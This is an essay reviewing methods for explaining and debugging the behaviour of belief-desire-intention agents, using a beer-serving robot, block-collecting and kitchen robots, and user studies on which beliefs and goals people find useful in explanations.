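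Winikoff demonstrates the method on an agent that collects coloured blocks from four rooms and must deliver a red, a yellow and a blue one, in that order. The agent delivers the first two correctly. It then picks up a blue block, b3, but instead of delivering it, goes to another blue block, b2. The agent tries to pick up b2 and fails because its gripper is full. It then delivers b3, which completes the task, but the programmer wants to know what went wrong.

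The programmer first asks why the agent tried to pick up b2. The debugger traces this to the goal of delivering blocks and to a plan whose condition was true: b2 is blue, the next colour needed is blue, and the agent is not holding b2. It also shows that the plan before it in the program did not apply, and that the preceding step, going to b2, had succeeded. The programmer next asks why the agent did not go to the delivery area instead, and learns that it did, but later. So the right plan exists, but the wrong one came first. The programmer then asks why the wrong plan's condition was true. It became true when the agent put down the yellow block, which made blue the next colour needed; the rest of the condition already held. Finally, the programmer asks why the agent believed it was not holding b2, and learns that it had believed this since the start of the run.

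At this point the programmer sees the mistake. The condition should require that the agent is holding no block at all, and it only checks for the block the agent is about to fetch. The debugger does not detect this. Every answer it gave was correct, and the last one was useful only because it struck the programmer as odd. But four questions led to a single faulty condition, without the programmer having to search backwards through the agent's beliefs. (A tool that stores a whole run and lets the developer step through it in both directions, as in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, makes that search possible but leaves the developer to do it.)

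Winikoff's debugger can also explain why an action failed, which the beer robot's narrative could not do. To do this, it needs a separate specification of the environment that lists the precondition and effects of every action. If `get(beer)` requires an open fridge, for example, the debugger can explain that the action failed because this precondition was false. Someone has to write the specification correctly, however. Another limitation is that the model checks an action's precondition against the agent's own beliefs to determine whether the action succeeds, so a robot that wrongly believed the fridge was open would succeed in taking the beer.

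### Why the robot did not do something else

Both planted faults raise "why not" questions, which the dashboard can't accept. One is why the robot didn't open the fridge, and the other is why it didn't fetch one of the beers that had just arrived.

When a programmer asks Winikoff's debugger why the agent did not perform a step, the debugger looks for a plan for the same goal that contains the step. There are three possible answers: the plan's context condition was false, the agent started the plan but it failed before reaching the step, or an earlier plan succeeded and the agent never needed this one. If no plan for the goal contains the step, the goal could not have led to it directly.

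Winikoff's language lacks some of the features the beer robot uses, such as plans triggered by new beliefs, but the same idea applies. Asked why it did not take a beer after the delivery, the robot would answer that the plan for fetching one was not applicable, because it had no belief that there was beer in the fridge. The developer would then ask why it had no such belief. Hindriks treats this as asking why the agent believed the opposite, so the robot would answer that it had recorded, before the delivery, that the beer had run out. That is true but does not identify the fault, which is that nothing restored the belief after the delivery.

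To address this problem, Winikoff added a second kind of answer. The debugger also searches the program for steps that would have made the condition true, and explains why the agent did not perform them. He warns that these answers are speculative and may be numerous, and suggests giving them only on request or when the condition has never been true. They would help if the developer had put `+available(beer,fridge)` in a plan that was never applicable. In the planted fault, however, the line is missing from the delivery plan and appears nowhere else in the program, so the search can't find it. The first fault presents the same difficulty. If asked why it did not open the fridge, the robot could only reply that no plan for the goal includes that step.

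Algorithmic debugging avoids this by having the debugger question the programmer instead. It picks out parts of the run and asks whether each result is correct. If a computation gave a wrong result but every smaller computation inside it was correct, the fault must be in the computation itself. The technique comes from the logic programming language Prolog, and a version for BDI agents appeared in 2023.

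For the second fault, the debugger might first show what the robot believes after dealing with the delivery and ask whether those beliefs are correct. They are not, because the belief about the beer is missing. The debugger might then ask about the goal `has(owner,beer)`, which the robot pursued as part of dealing with the delivery. Ordering beer was correct given what the robot believed when it started on this goal, so the fault must be in the delivery plan. The method can find an omission because the programmer's answers supply the expectation missing from the program. But the programmer has to judge one result after another, and a wrong judgement will send the search to the wrong place.

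### Logging from outside or building explanation in

Yan and colleagues attach their logger to the interpreter and leave the agent's program unchanged. In *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)* (2024), Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey want developers to build agents so that every decision produces its own explanation. In *Explainable Agents (XAg) by Design* (2024), Rodriguez and Thangarajah argue that explainability should be a standard quality of well-made software, like modularity, rather than an add-on.

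Their design pattern, TriQPAN, divides each decision into five steps, which give it its name:

1. Trigger: an event starts the decision, for example a change in a belief.
2. Query: the agent looks up the information it needs.
3. Process: it selects what to do.
4. Action: it does it, which may just mean updating a belief.
5. Notify: it publishes a record of the trigger, the information, the criteria and the chosen action.

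The notification from one decision can trigger the next, so adopting a goal leads to activating it and then to selecting a plan. A decision may depend only on its trigger and its queries, with no hidden memory, so anyone with a complete record can repeat the decision later and check that it comes out the same.

Rodriguez and colleagues built the pattern into the part of SARL, an agent programming language, that handles goals and plans. They store the records in a database that users can query, and a developer who uses the built-in goals gets the records with little or no extra work. The Jason logger is also built into the software that runs the agent, but SARL's records are richer. In one of the two case studies, an agent that fetches coffee can explain why it did not choose to get it from a colleague's office. The short answer is a list of ratings, 30% for the staff kitchen and 0% for the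 office and the shop, which Rodriguez and colleagues call obscure. But the stored record also includes the formula behind each rating, which shows that the office scored zero because the colleague was out.

The second case study is a search-and-rescue drone that reacts to events without using goals. As it flies, it reports each decision with a reason. It heads for a newly detected object because it identifies the closest object first, returns to base because its battery is low, and ignores another object on the way because returning has priority. The last report explains why the drone did not do something, without anyone having to ask.

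For the drone, however, the developer writes the reasons by hand. The code for a low battery stores the text "Recharge on LOW Battery" in the record, and a separate line changes the destination. If someone later changed the rule but not the text, the drone would give a false explanation, and a developer looking for a bug would be worse off than with no explanation. Even SARL's built-in plan selection stores the phrase "highest applicability" on one line and picks the plan with the highest rating on the next, although the platform's own developers maintain both lines. A logger attached to the interpreter records fewer reasons, but it is harder for a programmer to make them false by accident.

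TriQPAN would not have helped with the fridge fault, because when an action affects only the outside world, the agent learns of it later through its perceptions, and the pattern does not record the environment's rules. It might have helped more with the repeated order. SARL has no "why not" query for beliefs, but it can check whether one event always follows another within a given time. A developer could ask whether the robot always updates its belief about the beer soon after a delivery, and the answer would be no. As in algorithmic debugging, the developer has to supply the expectation. Rodriguez and colleagues illustrate their system with sample answers from the two case studies but do not test whether it helps anyone find a fault.

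### Trying an action without carrying it out

All these methods examine a run that has already happened. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) also want answers about actions nobody has yet asked the robot to take. Their example is a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store, measures radiation and must keep its distance from the storage drums. A safety inspector might ask, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?"

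In their design, a BDI agent makes the robot's high-level decisions, and an explainer beside it receives the same sensor data and records which plans the agent chose and why. The explainer uses this record to answer questions about the past. To answer the inspector, it does a dry run. It instructs the agent to go to Waypoint X and has it reason about the instruction without moving the robot. The agent finds that it cannot execute the plan, and the explainer reports that the waypoint is too close to a drum. The dry run requires a reasoning cycle that the explainer can start on demand, and most agents would have to be modified to provide one. Luckcuck and colleagues present the architecture as a vision and had not implemented it.

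From a single refusal, the inspector learns only about one waypoint and the rover's current beliefs. To show that the agent will never choose to go too close to a drum, Luckcuck and colleagues look to model checking, in which a program examines every possible execution of the agent's code. They also caution that explanations derived from debugging tools, such as those of Hindriks and Winikoff, may suit software developers better than other people. In *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020) nevertheless applied earlier work on debugging agent programs to answering questions from robots' end-users.

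A dry run could show the beer robot's owner why no beer is coming. The robot could try out the request, find that `too_much(beer)` rules out the plan for fetching a beer, and report that condition. The same test would miss the closed fridge, because the faulty plan's context condition is true and the robot would conclude that it can bring the beer. To detect this fault, the robot would have to simulate each step of the plan, using a model of the house in which a closed fridge stops it from taking anything out.

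## The same refusal explained to the robot's owner

The owner asked for a beer, received an apology, and has never heard of intentions or context conditions. For such users, Yan and colleagues propose a third narrative, at the domain level, which uses only the vocabulary of the application's requirements. They sketched this level in their 2025 paper but did not implement it, so the owner's narrative and answer below are illustrations rather than tool output.

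### From a use case to an answer

The sketch starts from a use case, a structured description of how a system should respond when someone wants something from it. In the one for the beer robot, called "Get a Beer", everything goes well in six steps:

1. The owner asks the robot for a beer.
2. The robot checks the request against the daily limit.
3. It checks that the fridge contains at least one beer.
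4. It goes to the fridge and picks up the beer.
5. It delivers the beer.
6. The owner thanks the robot.

This course has two extensions. If the limit rules out the beer at step 2, the robot tells the owner it can't deliver it. If the fridge is empty at step 3, the robot says so, asks whether to order more, and places the order once the owner confirms.

Each of these interactions can become a domain event, which is an occurrence described in the application's terms. The owner would read the refusal as a sequence of three events: the robot received the request, determined that the daily limit ruled it out, and refused with a message. If the owner asks why the robot refused, the answer is the second event.

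The owner can also ask why the robot did not deliver the beer, a question the prototype's dashboard cannot accept. The owner can ask this because the use case's extensions describe what the robot does when it fails to deliver. This only works for failures that somebody foresaw. For example, the use case has no extension for a robot that cannot get the bottle out of a closed fridge, so the owner's narrative would stop after the stock check.

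### The links and mappings as printed

To generate this answer, a program needs the same three parts as at the lower levels: a set of events (E²), an explanation function (ρ²) and a mapping function (b²) from design-level events. Yan and colleagues list eight types of domain event, three explanatory links and two mappings, and they call the mappings incomplete examples. A dash in the table means that they give no entry.

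| Domain event | What explains it (ρ²) | Design-level events beneath it (b²) |
|---|---|---|
| New beer requested | – | New Goal `has(owner,beer)` |
| Daily limit validated | – | – |
| Daily limit not validated | – | – |
| Beers availability checked | – | – |
| Beer delivered | Daily limit validated; Beer available | – |
| Beer request refused due to daily limits | Daily limit not validated | Goal Dropped `has(owner,beer)`, with the repair plan `too_much_beer` |
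| Beer request refused due to unavailability | – | – |
| New stock ordered | New beer requested; Beer not available | – |

The event "Daily limit not validated" should be the answer to the owner's question, but it has no mapping. A program that used only the printed rules could include the refusal in the narrative but not the reason for it.

Adding a mapping for the missing event would not be enough, because explanations at neighbouring levels must agree. Whatever the reason maps to at the design level must explain whatever the refusal maps to there. In the printed mapping, the refusal corresponds to a dropped goal, and nothing at the design level explains a dropped goal, so no mapping for the reason can meet this requirement.

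A different choice does meet it. Suppose the refusal corresponds to the robot's action of telling the owner `too_much(beer)`, and the failed check corresponds to the new intention that uses the plan `too_much_beer`:

b²(Beer request refused due to daily limits) = {Action Executed}

b²(Daily limit not validated) = {New Intention}

At the design level, the new intention explains the action, so the two levels agree. The mapping is also faithful to this program, because the interpreter selects the refusal plan only when `too_much(beer)` holds. But the mapping depends on the plan having a recognisable name. If it were tied to a generated label such as `p__3`, it could break when someone edits the program.

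The other printed mapping turns every new goal `has(owner,beer)` into the event that the owner asked for a beer. But the robot also adopts this goal by itself after the supermarket has delivered, so in ordinary use the owner would read about a second request that nobody made. To avoid this, the mapping would have to check where the goal came from.

### What people have to supply

Someone has to write all three parts for each application. The implementation level can follow Jason's reasoning cycle and the design level can follow the BDI model, but the third level has no general theory of beer delivery to follow. Yan and colleagues say the mapping is "clearly not unique" and depends on the views of designers and domain experts.

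The same is true of the causal links. In the table, the validated limit and the available beer explain a delivery, but the owner's request does not. An owner who asked why the robot had brought a beer would be told about the limit and the stock, though they might reasonably have expected "because you asked for one". The request does count as part of the reason for new stock. Neither choice is exactly wrong, but both are decisions about what the owner already knows, and another analyst could have decided differently.

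The wording also needs care, because Yan and colleagues describe the failed check by saying that the robot did not validate the daily limit, and an owner could take this to mean that the robot forgot to check.

Much of this material may already exist in a project's documents. A user story is a short statement of what a user wants and why, and a system story does the same from the system's side. Yan and colleagues recommend the method of Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff, which links the two kinds of story and attaches acceptance criteria, the conditions a finished system must meet. They give no stories for the robot, but an invented pair might be "As the owner, I want the robot to bring me a beer so that I can stay on the sofa" and "As the robot, I want to count today's beers so that the owner stays within the Department's limit".

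The "so that" clauses are attractive because they already state a reason, but they don't fit ρ² directly. ρ² returns earlier events from the narrative, whereas staying within the limit is a purpose. An analyst could use the story to see that the count matters and then write a link from the failed check to the refusal, but that link would leave out the purpose.

Domain-driven design could also supply E² as a by-product of normal work. In this approach, programmers and domain experts work out a shared vocabulary for the application and build the program around it, often starting from the events that matter to the business. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires more, since the team must also write down which domain events cause which, and which patterns of design-level events correspond to them.

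In *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, Bersani, Camilli and colleagues treat explanation as a requirement that a team specifies in advance. The team states what needs explaining, to whom, in which context, and by which factors. The factors must be meaningful to the recipient, and the system must be able to measure them when the behaviour occurs. For the refusal, the recipient is the owner and the obvious factors are the number of beers served today and the limit, but the domain events above contain neither number.

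Bersani and colleagues also want the people who receive the explanations to judge them. In their hospital example, a nurse competes with a robot for a medical kit and rates a sample of explanations from 1 to 5. The requirement might be an average above 4. Such a rating can show that the nurse finds the explanations useful, but not that they are true.

Later work has not got much further. In their 2026 summary, Yan and colleagues again name use cases and stories as sources for the domain level, but they do not build it. A course project at the University of Bologna, *Understanding the behavior of BDI agents at different levels of abstraction*, aims to rebuild the framework with declarative sifting patterns. Each pattern describes a sequence of events, such as a request followed by a refusal for the same goal, and a program finds matches in the trace. This could make mappings easier to write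 and change. According to its abstract, the project will provide a language for extracting higher-level narratives from raw traces. The abstract does not report a working domain level, and someone would still have to decide what each pattern means to the owner.

### The eleventh beer

A domain-level answer can match the requirement and still misdescribe the program. The "greater than" in the beer robot's rule provides an example, although Yan and colleagues do not mention it and one has to read their printed code to find it. If the robot has delivered every beer so far, the rule and the apology come apart at the eleventh request:

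| Request | Beers already recorded | What a limit of ten requires | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth | 9 | Serve | Serves |
| Eleventh | 10 | Refuse | Serves |
| Twelfth | 11 | Refuse | Refuses |

The owner's narrative would record that the robot validated the daily limit and delivered the beer at the eleventh request, and that the limit ruled out the twelfth. Each entry looks like a step in the use case, so an owner who compared the entries with the use case would find nothing wrong. But the event takes its name from the requirement and occurs whenever the program's own test gives a certain result, so the name hides any error in the test.

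The test and the message can't both be right, but the code alone doesn't show which is wrong. The informal description of the robot mentions a daily limit without giving a number, so the Department may have meant eleven, in which case the message is wrong. An acceptance criterion specifying what should happen at the eleventh request would have exposed the conflict before anyone wrote an explanation.

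An explanation that included the count could also expose it, without being tedious at this level. "You have had eleven beers today and the limit is ten" is short and needs no knowledge of programming. But the design-level explanation function never returns a belief, so a domain-level answer based on the eleven `consumed` records would again break the agreement between levels.

The use case and the program also differ in other ways. In the use case, when the fridge is empty, the robot asks the owner before ordering more beer. The printed plan sends the order to the supermarket immediately, and its condition does not include the daily limit. The robot can therefore buy five more beers for an owner who has already had eleven, then refuse to serve them. A domain narrative could correctly report "New stock ordered" here, but if the mapping added the owner's confirmation because the use case requires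 it, the narrative would report something that never happened.

### Whose reason is it?

The robot refuses because of a limit that, according to the original description, the Department of Health hard-wired into it. The robot has no belief about alcohol and health and no goal of protecting anyone, so "the robot refused because it was concerned about your drinking" would be false. "The Department wants you to drink less" may be true, but it gives the Department's reason rather than the robot's.

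*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a framework called the ladder of intentions, which separates such answers. The ladder runs from the executed action at the bottom to the designer's intentions at the top, and each level contains the causes of the one below. At the bottom, one asks why the agent chose an action and why it believed the action would carry out its plan or policy. Further up, one asks why it followed that policy and how the policy was meant to serve its desires, and then why it gave one desire priority over another.

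For the refusal, the answers run out before the top:

- The robot sent the apology because this was a step in its refusal plan.
- It adopted that plan because the goal of getting the owner a beer had failed and `too_much(beer)` held.
- It has no answer to why the limit mattered more than the owner's request. It never weighed them against each other. The limit is a condition on the delivery plan, so the plan was simply unavailable.
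- The reason for that condition lies with the people who specified and programmed the robot.

Montese's own example is a self-driving car that intends to change lanes safely and brakes when another vehicle cuts in. She wants the car to be able to explain that it put safety before the lane change. She is still working on how to infer such priorities from observed behaviour. Observation has an advantage over the use case, because someone who watched the beer robot for long enough and kept count would conclude that its limit was eleven.

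The domain-level answer gives the daily limit as the reason but leaves out who set it. The robot's apology mentions the Department of Health, because the programmer included it in the text. An owner who reads the apology and then asks for an explanation will therefore get less information than the apology already gave.

Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025), in *Who Am I Dealing With?*, argue that explaining only the robot can mislead people, because it draws attention away from whoever arranged the situation. In their setting, a robot plans the shortest safe route to a flag, and a designer wants it to pass some advertisements on the way. The designer blocks the other routes with boxes or makes the robot too wide for a gap. "The robot is too wide for that passage" is a true explanation, but it hides why the passage is narrow.

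Their remedy first explains why the robot's plan is the best one in the actual world. It then shows that every best plan in this world also serves the designer's goal, and identifies something the designer could have set differently so that some best plan would not have served that goal. The beer robot is a BDI agent, not a planner of this kind, but one can ask the same question about it. If the designers had left out the belief `limit(beer,10)`, the rule for too much beer would never have held, and the robot would have delivered the twelfth beer as long as there was one in the fridge.

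Caglar and colleagues tested their explanations on 120 people, who each chose routes in six scenarios. Participants received a fixed payment, so each advertisement they sat through took a little time without earning them more. One third received no explanation, one third an explanation of the robot's choice, and one third an explanation of both the robot's choice and the designer's goal. In the scenarios with two routes, the group given only the robot's explanation chose the route without advertisements 55.8% of the time, compared with 18.3% for the group also told the designer's goal. People in that last group also trusted the designer more, with an average rating of 0.77 against 0.71.

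So people who learned what the designer wanted mostly went along with it. Caglar and colleagues suggest that people didn't resist the advertisements because each one added only about three seconds. Some comments also show that participants took the designer's wish as part of their instructions, so the study is a poor guide to what a beer drinker would do on learning about the Department of Health. It does suggest that a fuller explanation may not necessarily help people pursue their own interests, even when they understand it.

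Caglar and colleagues also doubt that designers will usually provide such explanations, since designers may want to hide their influence. They expect an independent tool to provide them instead. In the framework of Yan and colleagues, designers and domain experts write the domain events and the links between them. Suppose the supermarket had paid the robot's manufacturer to make it order five beers at a time. The owner could ask why the robot had ordered new stock and get the correct answer that someone had wanted a beer and the fridge was empty.

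## Which beliefs and goals people want to hear: training and kitchen studies

Yan and colleagues used their own judgement to decide which earlier event should explain a given one. Other researchers have asked people to choose. The first experiments were in virtual training, where software agents play a trainee's colleagues or opponents and the trainee needs to understand afterwards why the agents behaved as they did. Later experiments involve robots in the home.

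### The goal hierarchy

*Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, 2010) tests explanations of a virtual firefighter's actions. *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* (Harbers, Broekens and colleagues) compares that experiment with two others. In all three, the explanations came from a goal hierarchy, a tree with the agent's main goal at the top, subgoals below it, and actions the agent can carry out directly at the bottom. A subgoal or action may have an adoption condition, which is a belief the agent must hold before adopting that subgoal or action. This is similar to the context condition of a Jason plan.

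A goal can relate to the items below it in four ways:

- *all*: the agent must achieve every one of them
- *seq*: it must achieve every one of them in a fixed order
- *one*: it must achieve exactly one of them
- *if*: it must achieve an item only when it has certain beliefs

Suppose an agent wants to buy ingredients. It takes money and then goes to the shop (*seq*), either by cycling or by driving (*one*). If someone asks why it cycled, a program can answer with the parent goal, going to the shop, or the goal two levels up, buying ingredients. It can also answer with the belief that enabled the choice, for example that the car is at the garage. Alternatively, it can explain an action by what the agent will do next, for example that the agent took money because it wanted to go to the shop. A program can produce any of these answers mechanically, and all of them are true.

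### Firefighters and pancakes

The earliest of the three experiments used eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy. They played through a simulated fire aboard a ship for about 20 minutes, then explained twelve of the virtual characters' actions in their own words, as they would to help a trainee. Their 88 explanations were short, with 62 containing a single belief or goal and 26 containing two. The instructors then chose the most useful of four ready-made explanations for each action.

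In the 2010 firefighting experiment, 20 people unfamiliar with the job read about a house fire and made the same kind of choice for 16 actions by the leading firefighter. The percentages show how often each group chose each explanation, and a dash marks an option that was not offered.

| Type of action | Group | Parent goal | Goal two levels up | Enabling belief | Next goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
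| *all* | instructors | 33% | 50% | 13% | – |
| *all* | novices | 25% | 16% | 50% | 9% |
| *seq* | instructors | 51% | 21% | 28% | – |
| *seq* | novices | 43% | 14% | 34% | 10% |
| *one* | novices | 8% | 8% | 85% | 0% |
| *if* | novices | 2% | 2% | 97% | 0% |

(The instructors could also choose the belief two levels up, but almost never did.)

When the agent had picked one of several options, or had acted only because some condition held, the novices overwhelmingly wanted to hear the belief. For steps in a fixed sequence, they tended to prefer the parent goal, but there was little agreement among them.

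The instructors preferred goals more than the novices did. Harbers and colleagues suggest that experts may look at the bigger picture, or may not realise that trainees can work out the goals themselves. Beliefs are harder to guess, so a novice learns more from them. These explanations are plausible, but the two groups also judged different actions in different scenarios. Their choices were fairly similar for sequential actions. The large gap is in the *all* row, where the instructors' figures come from eight people judging three actions.

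Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, moved to a task that most people know, making pancakes. Thirty people who could make them rated explanations of a virtual cook's actions from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for naturalness. Ten people saw only parent goals, ten only enabling beliefs, and ten only the next goal or action. The average usefulness ratings, which leave out one of the eleven actions, were:

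| Type of action | Parent goal | Enabling belief | Next goal or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| *all* | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| *one* | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| *seq* | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Broekens and colleagues correctly predicted that the best rule would depend on the type of action, but the pattern was not the one they expected. Parent goals did slightly better on average. The next goal was the best explanation for actions of the *all* type and the worst for the other two types.

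None of the rules scored well. Harbers and colleagues describe the best scores as above the average of 2.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5 is 3, and only two of the nine ratings exceed it. One likely reason for the low ratings is that each explanation contained a single element. When the participants saw the cook's whole goal hierarchy and marked the elements they would use themselves, they chose 1.7 on average, often a belief together with a goal.

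Harbers and colleagues therefore recommend giving the parent goal and the enabling belief by default, with two exceptions. If the action is of type *all* and its parent goal is a step in a sequence, the explanation should add the next goal. If the agent chose one of several options, the goal two levels up should replace the parent goal, because "I cycle to the shop because I want to go to the shop" is a useless explanation. The second exception rests more on that argument than on data, since the novices chose either goal only 8% of the time for such actions.

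### Testing the combination

The recommendation to combine a belief with a goal went beyond what these experiments had tested. Kopecka, Such and Luck tested it in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* with 468 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read descriptions of 28 actions by a household robot, with one explanation per action, and rated how useful each explanation was from 1 to 7. A quarter of the explanations gave a belief (the robot prepared a meal because "it was close to a usual mealtime"), a quarter gave a goal, a quarter gave both, and the rest only restated the action.

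Each person's seven ratings for a type of explanation add up to a score of at most 49. The median was 42 for the combination of beliefs and goals, 38 for beliefs, 36 for goals and 20 for restating the action. The difference between beliefs and goals was not statistically significant. The combination scored higher than both, as Kopecka and colleagues had predicted in a registration filed before they collected the data. The combined explanations also contained more information, so the result doesn't show that people want this particular pair of elements rather than another.

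People who saw the robot as rational gave higher ratings to beliefs, goals and the combination alike, although the researchers had also expected them to favour beliefs in particular. Age may matter more. In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017) had a small humanoid robot explain actions that supported diabetes management to 19 children and 19 adults, and the adults were significantly more inclined than the children to prefer goals.

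### The same behaviour with different goals behind it

All of these explanations depend on how somebody drew the tree. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer describe an agent that plays a job applicant so that people can practise negotiating as an employer. In their first version, the agent proposed a 40-hour week because it wanted to explore both sides' wishes on working hours. This explanation described the program accurately but didn't help the trainee much. They then rebuilt the tree around the applicant's own wishes without changing any of the actions. In the new version, the agent proposed 40 hours because it wanted to work no more than that, so that it would have time to prepare for a trip.

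They call this difference the explanation context, the domain or level of description from which an explanation takes its concepts. The first tree used a procedural context and the second a psychological one. A physical context would refer to positions and objects, a social one to what the agent thinks of others, and an organisational one to roles, power relations, rules and norms.

Within any context, they split "Why did you perform this action?" into five questions:

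- What goal did you try to achieve?
- Why did you want to achieve that goal?
- Why does this action achieve it?
- Why did you act at that moment?
- Why did you do this and not something else?

Parent goals answer the opening question, and an enabling belief often answers the question about timing. The agent may not contain any knowledge of how an action produces its result, because it can act without it. A developer who wants the agent to explain this has to add that knowledge.

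Harbers and colleagues judged the second applicant more useful by inspection and did not test it on trainees. But the example makes the results of the experiments above harder to interpret. People may rate a parent goal poorly because they don't want goals, or only because the programmer put an uninformative one in that position.

### A kitchen robot that goes to the wrong place first

The training studies chose in advance which actions to explain. A robot at home also has to decide when to speak, because explaining every action would soon become annoying. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) surveyed 33 students, researchers and faculty members about this in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. Participants saw a still picture of a robot in a kitchen and read descriptions of household tasks in which it did something unexpected. In the paper's main example, a user asks the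 robot to load the used cups into the dishwasher. The robot is near the table with the cups, but it goes to the dishwasher and opens it.

Most participants answered for only some of the six scenarios. For each one, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). Wang and colleagues describe this as "three times as likely", which overstates the effect. If they entered the ratings as 1 to 5, their model implies that about 42% of people who were not at all surprised would want an explanation, compared with about 70% of those one point higher. Surprise is therefore a useful signal, but many unsurprised people would want an explanation too. Wang and colleagues also used the 120 answers as their sample size, although these came from 33 people.

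The participants then rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness:

| What the explanation contains | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| Key contextual factors and a redundant later action | 4.06 |
| An extensive set of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive set of current intentions | 3.34 |
| A high-level goal | 1.59 |
| A specific action | 1.53 |

Wang and colleagues use "key contextual factors" to mean the beliefs or context conditions that underlie the robot's current plan. They conclude that explanations should be concise. The averages support this, although the paper reports no statistical test of the differences. The averages also suggest that saying too much is a smaller mistake than saying too little. Compared with explanations that gave only the key factors, those with a long list of beliefs averaged half a point lower, and those that gave only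 the high-level goal averaged almost three points lower.

The low rating for goals contrasts with the pancake study, where parent goals did best on average. A user who has just told the robot to load the cups already knows its high-level goal, whereas the parent goal of a single cooking step is much closer to the action and may be new to the user. "Give the goal" is therefore too vague a rule, because an explanation's value depends on which goal it gives and what the listener already knows.

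### Detecting a surprise and choosing the reason

Wang and colleagues turned these findings into two algorithms and built a prototype in Jason. One decides when to explain. For each action *a*, the robot keeps a set N(*a*) of the actions that the user expects to follow it. When the robot adopts a plan, it goes through the steps in pairs:

if aᵢ₊₁ ∉ N(aᵢ), explain aᵢ₊₁ and add it to N(aᵢ)

If the sets start empty, the robot explains every new pair of actions once. A programmer can also fill them beforehand with obvious pairs, such as opening a door and going through it, or keep separate sets for each user.

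This is a crude stand-in for surprise. Once the robot has explained a pair, it will stay silent the next time, even if it has a different reason. Wang and colleagues also did not check whether the pairs it picks out are the ones that surprise people.

The other algorithm decides what to say. The plans for the cups, in the Jason notation used earlier, are roughly:

```
+!storeCup(C) : used(C)
   <- !openDishwasherIfNeed; navigateTo(table); pickUp(C);
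      navigateTo(dishwasher); putDown(C).

+!openDishwasherIfNeed : not dishwasherDoor(open) & holding(none)
   <- navigateTo(dishwasher); openDoor(dishwasher).
```

To explain why the robot is going to the dishwasher, the algorithm collects the context conditions of the current intention and of all the intentions above it. Wang and colleagues call this set Γ (gamma). Here it contains three facts: the cup is used, the dishwasher is closed, and the robot is holding nothing. The algorithm then moves forward through the plan to the first step that changes one of these facts, which is opening the door. It returns the conditions together with the steps up to that point:

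E(aᵢ) = (Γᵢ, (aᵢ, …, aₖ))

In English, the robot is going to the dishwasher to open it because the dishwasher is closed, the robot's hands are free and the cup is used.

The printed algorithms do not quite produce this answer. The first compares steps only within one plan, starting with the second step, so it never checks going to the dishwasher, which is the first step of its plan. Comparing each action with the robot's previous one, as the accompanying text suggests, would solve this. The second algorithm collects conditions from the "parents" of an intention, which by the paper's definition exclude the intention itself. Followed literally, it would omit the closed door from the explanation and keep only the used cup. The worked example includes the current intention, which is evidently what Wang and colleagues meant.

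Another problem is that the algorithm returns every condition, whereas the survey participants preferred the key ones. In a deep hierarchy the list could become long. For the dishwasher, an easy remedy is to report only the condition that the final step changes, which is the closed door. This would not help with the beer robot, whose apology does not change how much the owner has drunk. The full list is better there because it includes `too_much(beer)`.

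Like Winikoff's debugger, the algorithm requires someone to write down the effects of each action. Wang and colleagues ran their prototype in simulation and did not show its explanations to users.

### One rule for every action

The dashboard's fixed rule leaves out the enabling belief. This suits some sequential steps but works poorly for the beer robot's refusal. The robot's apology depends on a condition, and the novices almost always chose the belief for such actions.

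Varying the rule with the type of action would be difficult in Jason, because a plan like the beer robot's lists its steps in order whether or not the order matters. A program reading the plan therefore can't reliably distinguish *all* from *seq*. Adding the context condition to every answer, as already suggested for the refusal, is much simpler, and the results from Kopecka and colleagues support it. The kitchen ratings suggest that an occasional unnecessary belief would do little harm.

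These results come mainly from people in the position of end-users. The navy instructors chose explanations on behalf of trainees, and the other participants were novices, home cooks, children, members of the public, and university staff and students. None of the studies recruited people as developers or designers of the agent, and none compared the three levels of description. Wang and colleagues credit the 2010 firefighting experiment with showing that the abstraction of goals affects understanding, but its participants only chose the explanations they considered most useful. The closest it came to comparing levels was comparing a parent goal with the goal above it, and both belonged to the same firefighting task.

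The explanations also mixed two of the levels that Yan and colleagues separate. "It was close to a usual mealtime" is a belief in the BDI sense, but it is phrased in everyday household language that an end-user already understands. The findings are therefore better evidence about what to include in a domain-level answer than in a design-level one. A designer checking whether a robot follows its intended plans may well want the full set of intentions that the kitchen participants rated at 3.34.

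## Choosing a coffee: explanations by values and by contrast

A belief can explain why an option was open to an agent, and a goal can explain what the option was for. If several options were open, neither explains why the agent chose one over the others. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues used values to explain this choice in *Why Bad Coffee?* (2021). Their example is Jo, an academic visiting another university who needs coffee.

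Jo can get coffee from three places. A machine in the kitchen makes poor coffee for free, but it only works with a staff card. His colleague Ann has a pod machine in her office that makes nice coffee, also for free, but he can only use it when she is there. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee at a high price. Jo cares most about quality, and less about saving money and not walking far.

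### The goal-plan tree

A goal-plan tree is a goal hierarchy like those in the training studies, in which each option for reaching a goal can have its own condition. An action can have a precondition too, and a postcondition, which holds once the agent has performed it. Jo's tree looks like this, with the preconditions and postconditions left out:

```
getCoffee: choose one
   getKitchenCoffee, if a staff card is available   [bad, free, distance]
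      getStaffCard: choose one
         getOwnCard, if Jo has a card
         getOthersCard, if a colleague is available
      then goto(kitchen), then getCoffee(kitchen)
   getOfficeCoffee, if Ann is in her office         [good, free, distance]
      goto(office), then getPod, then getCoffee(office)
   getShopCoffee, if Jo has money                   [very good, expensive, distance]
      goto(shop), then pay(shop), then getCoffee(shop)
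```

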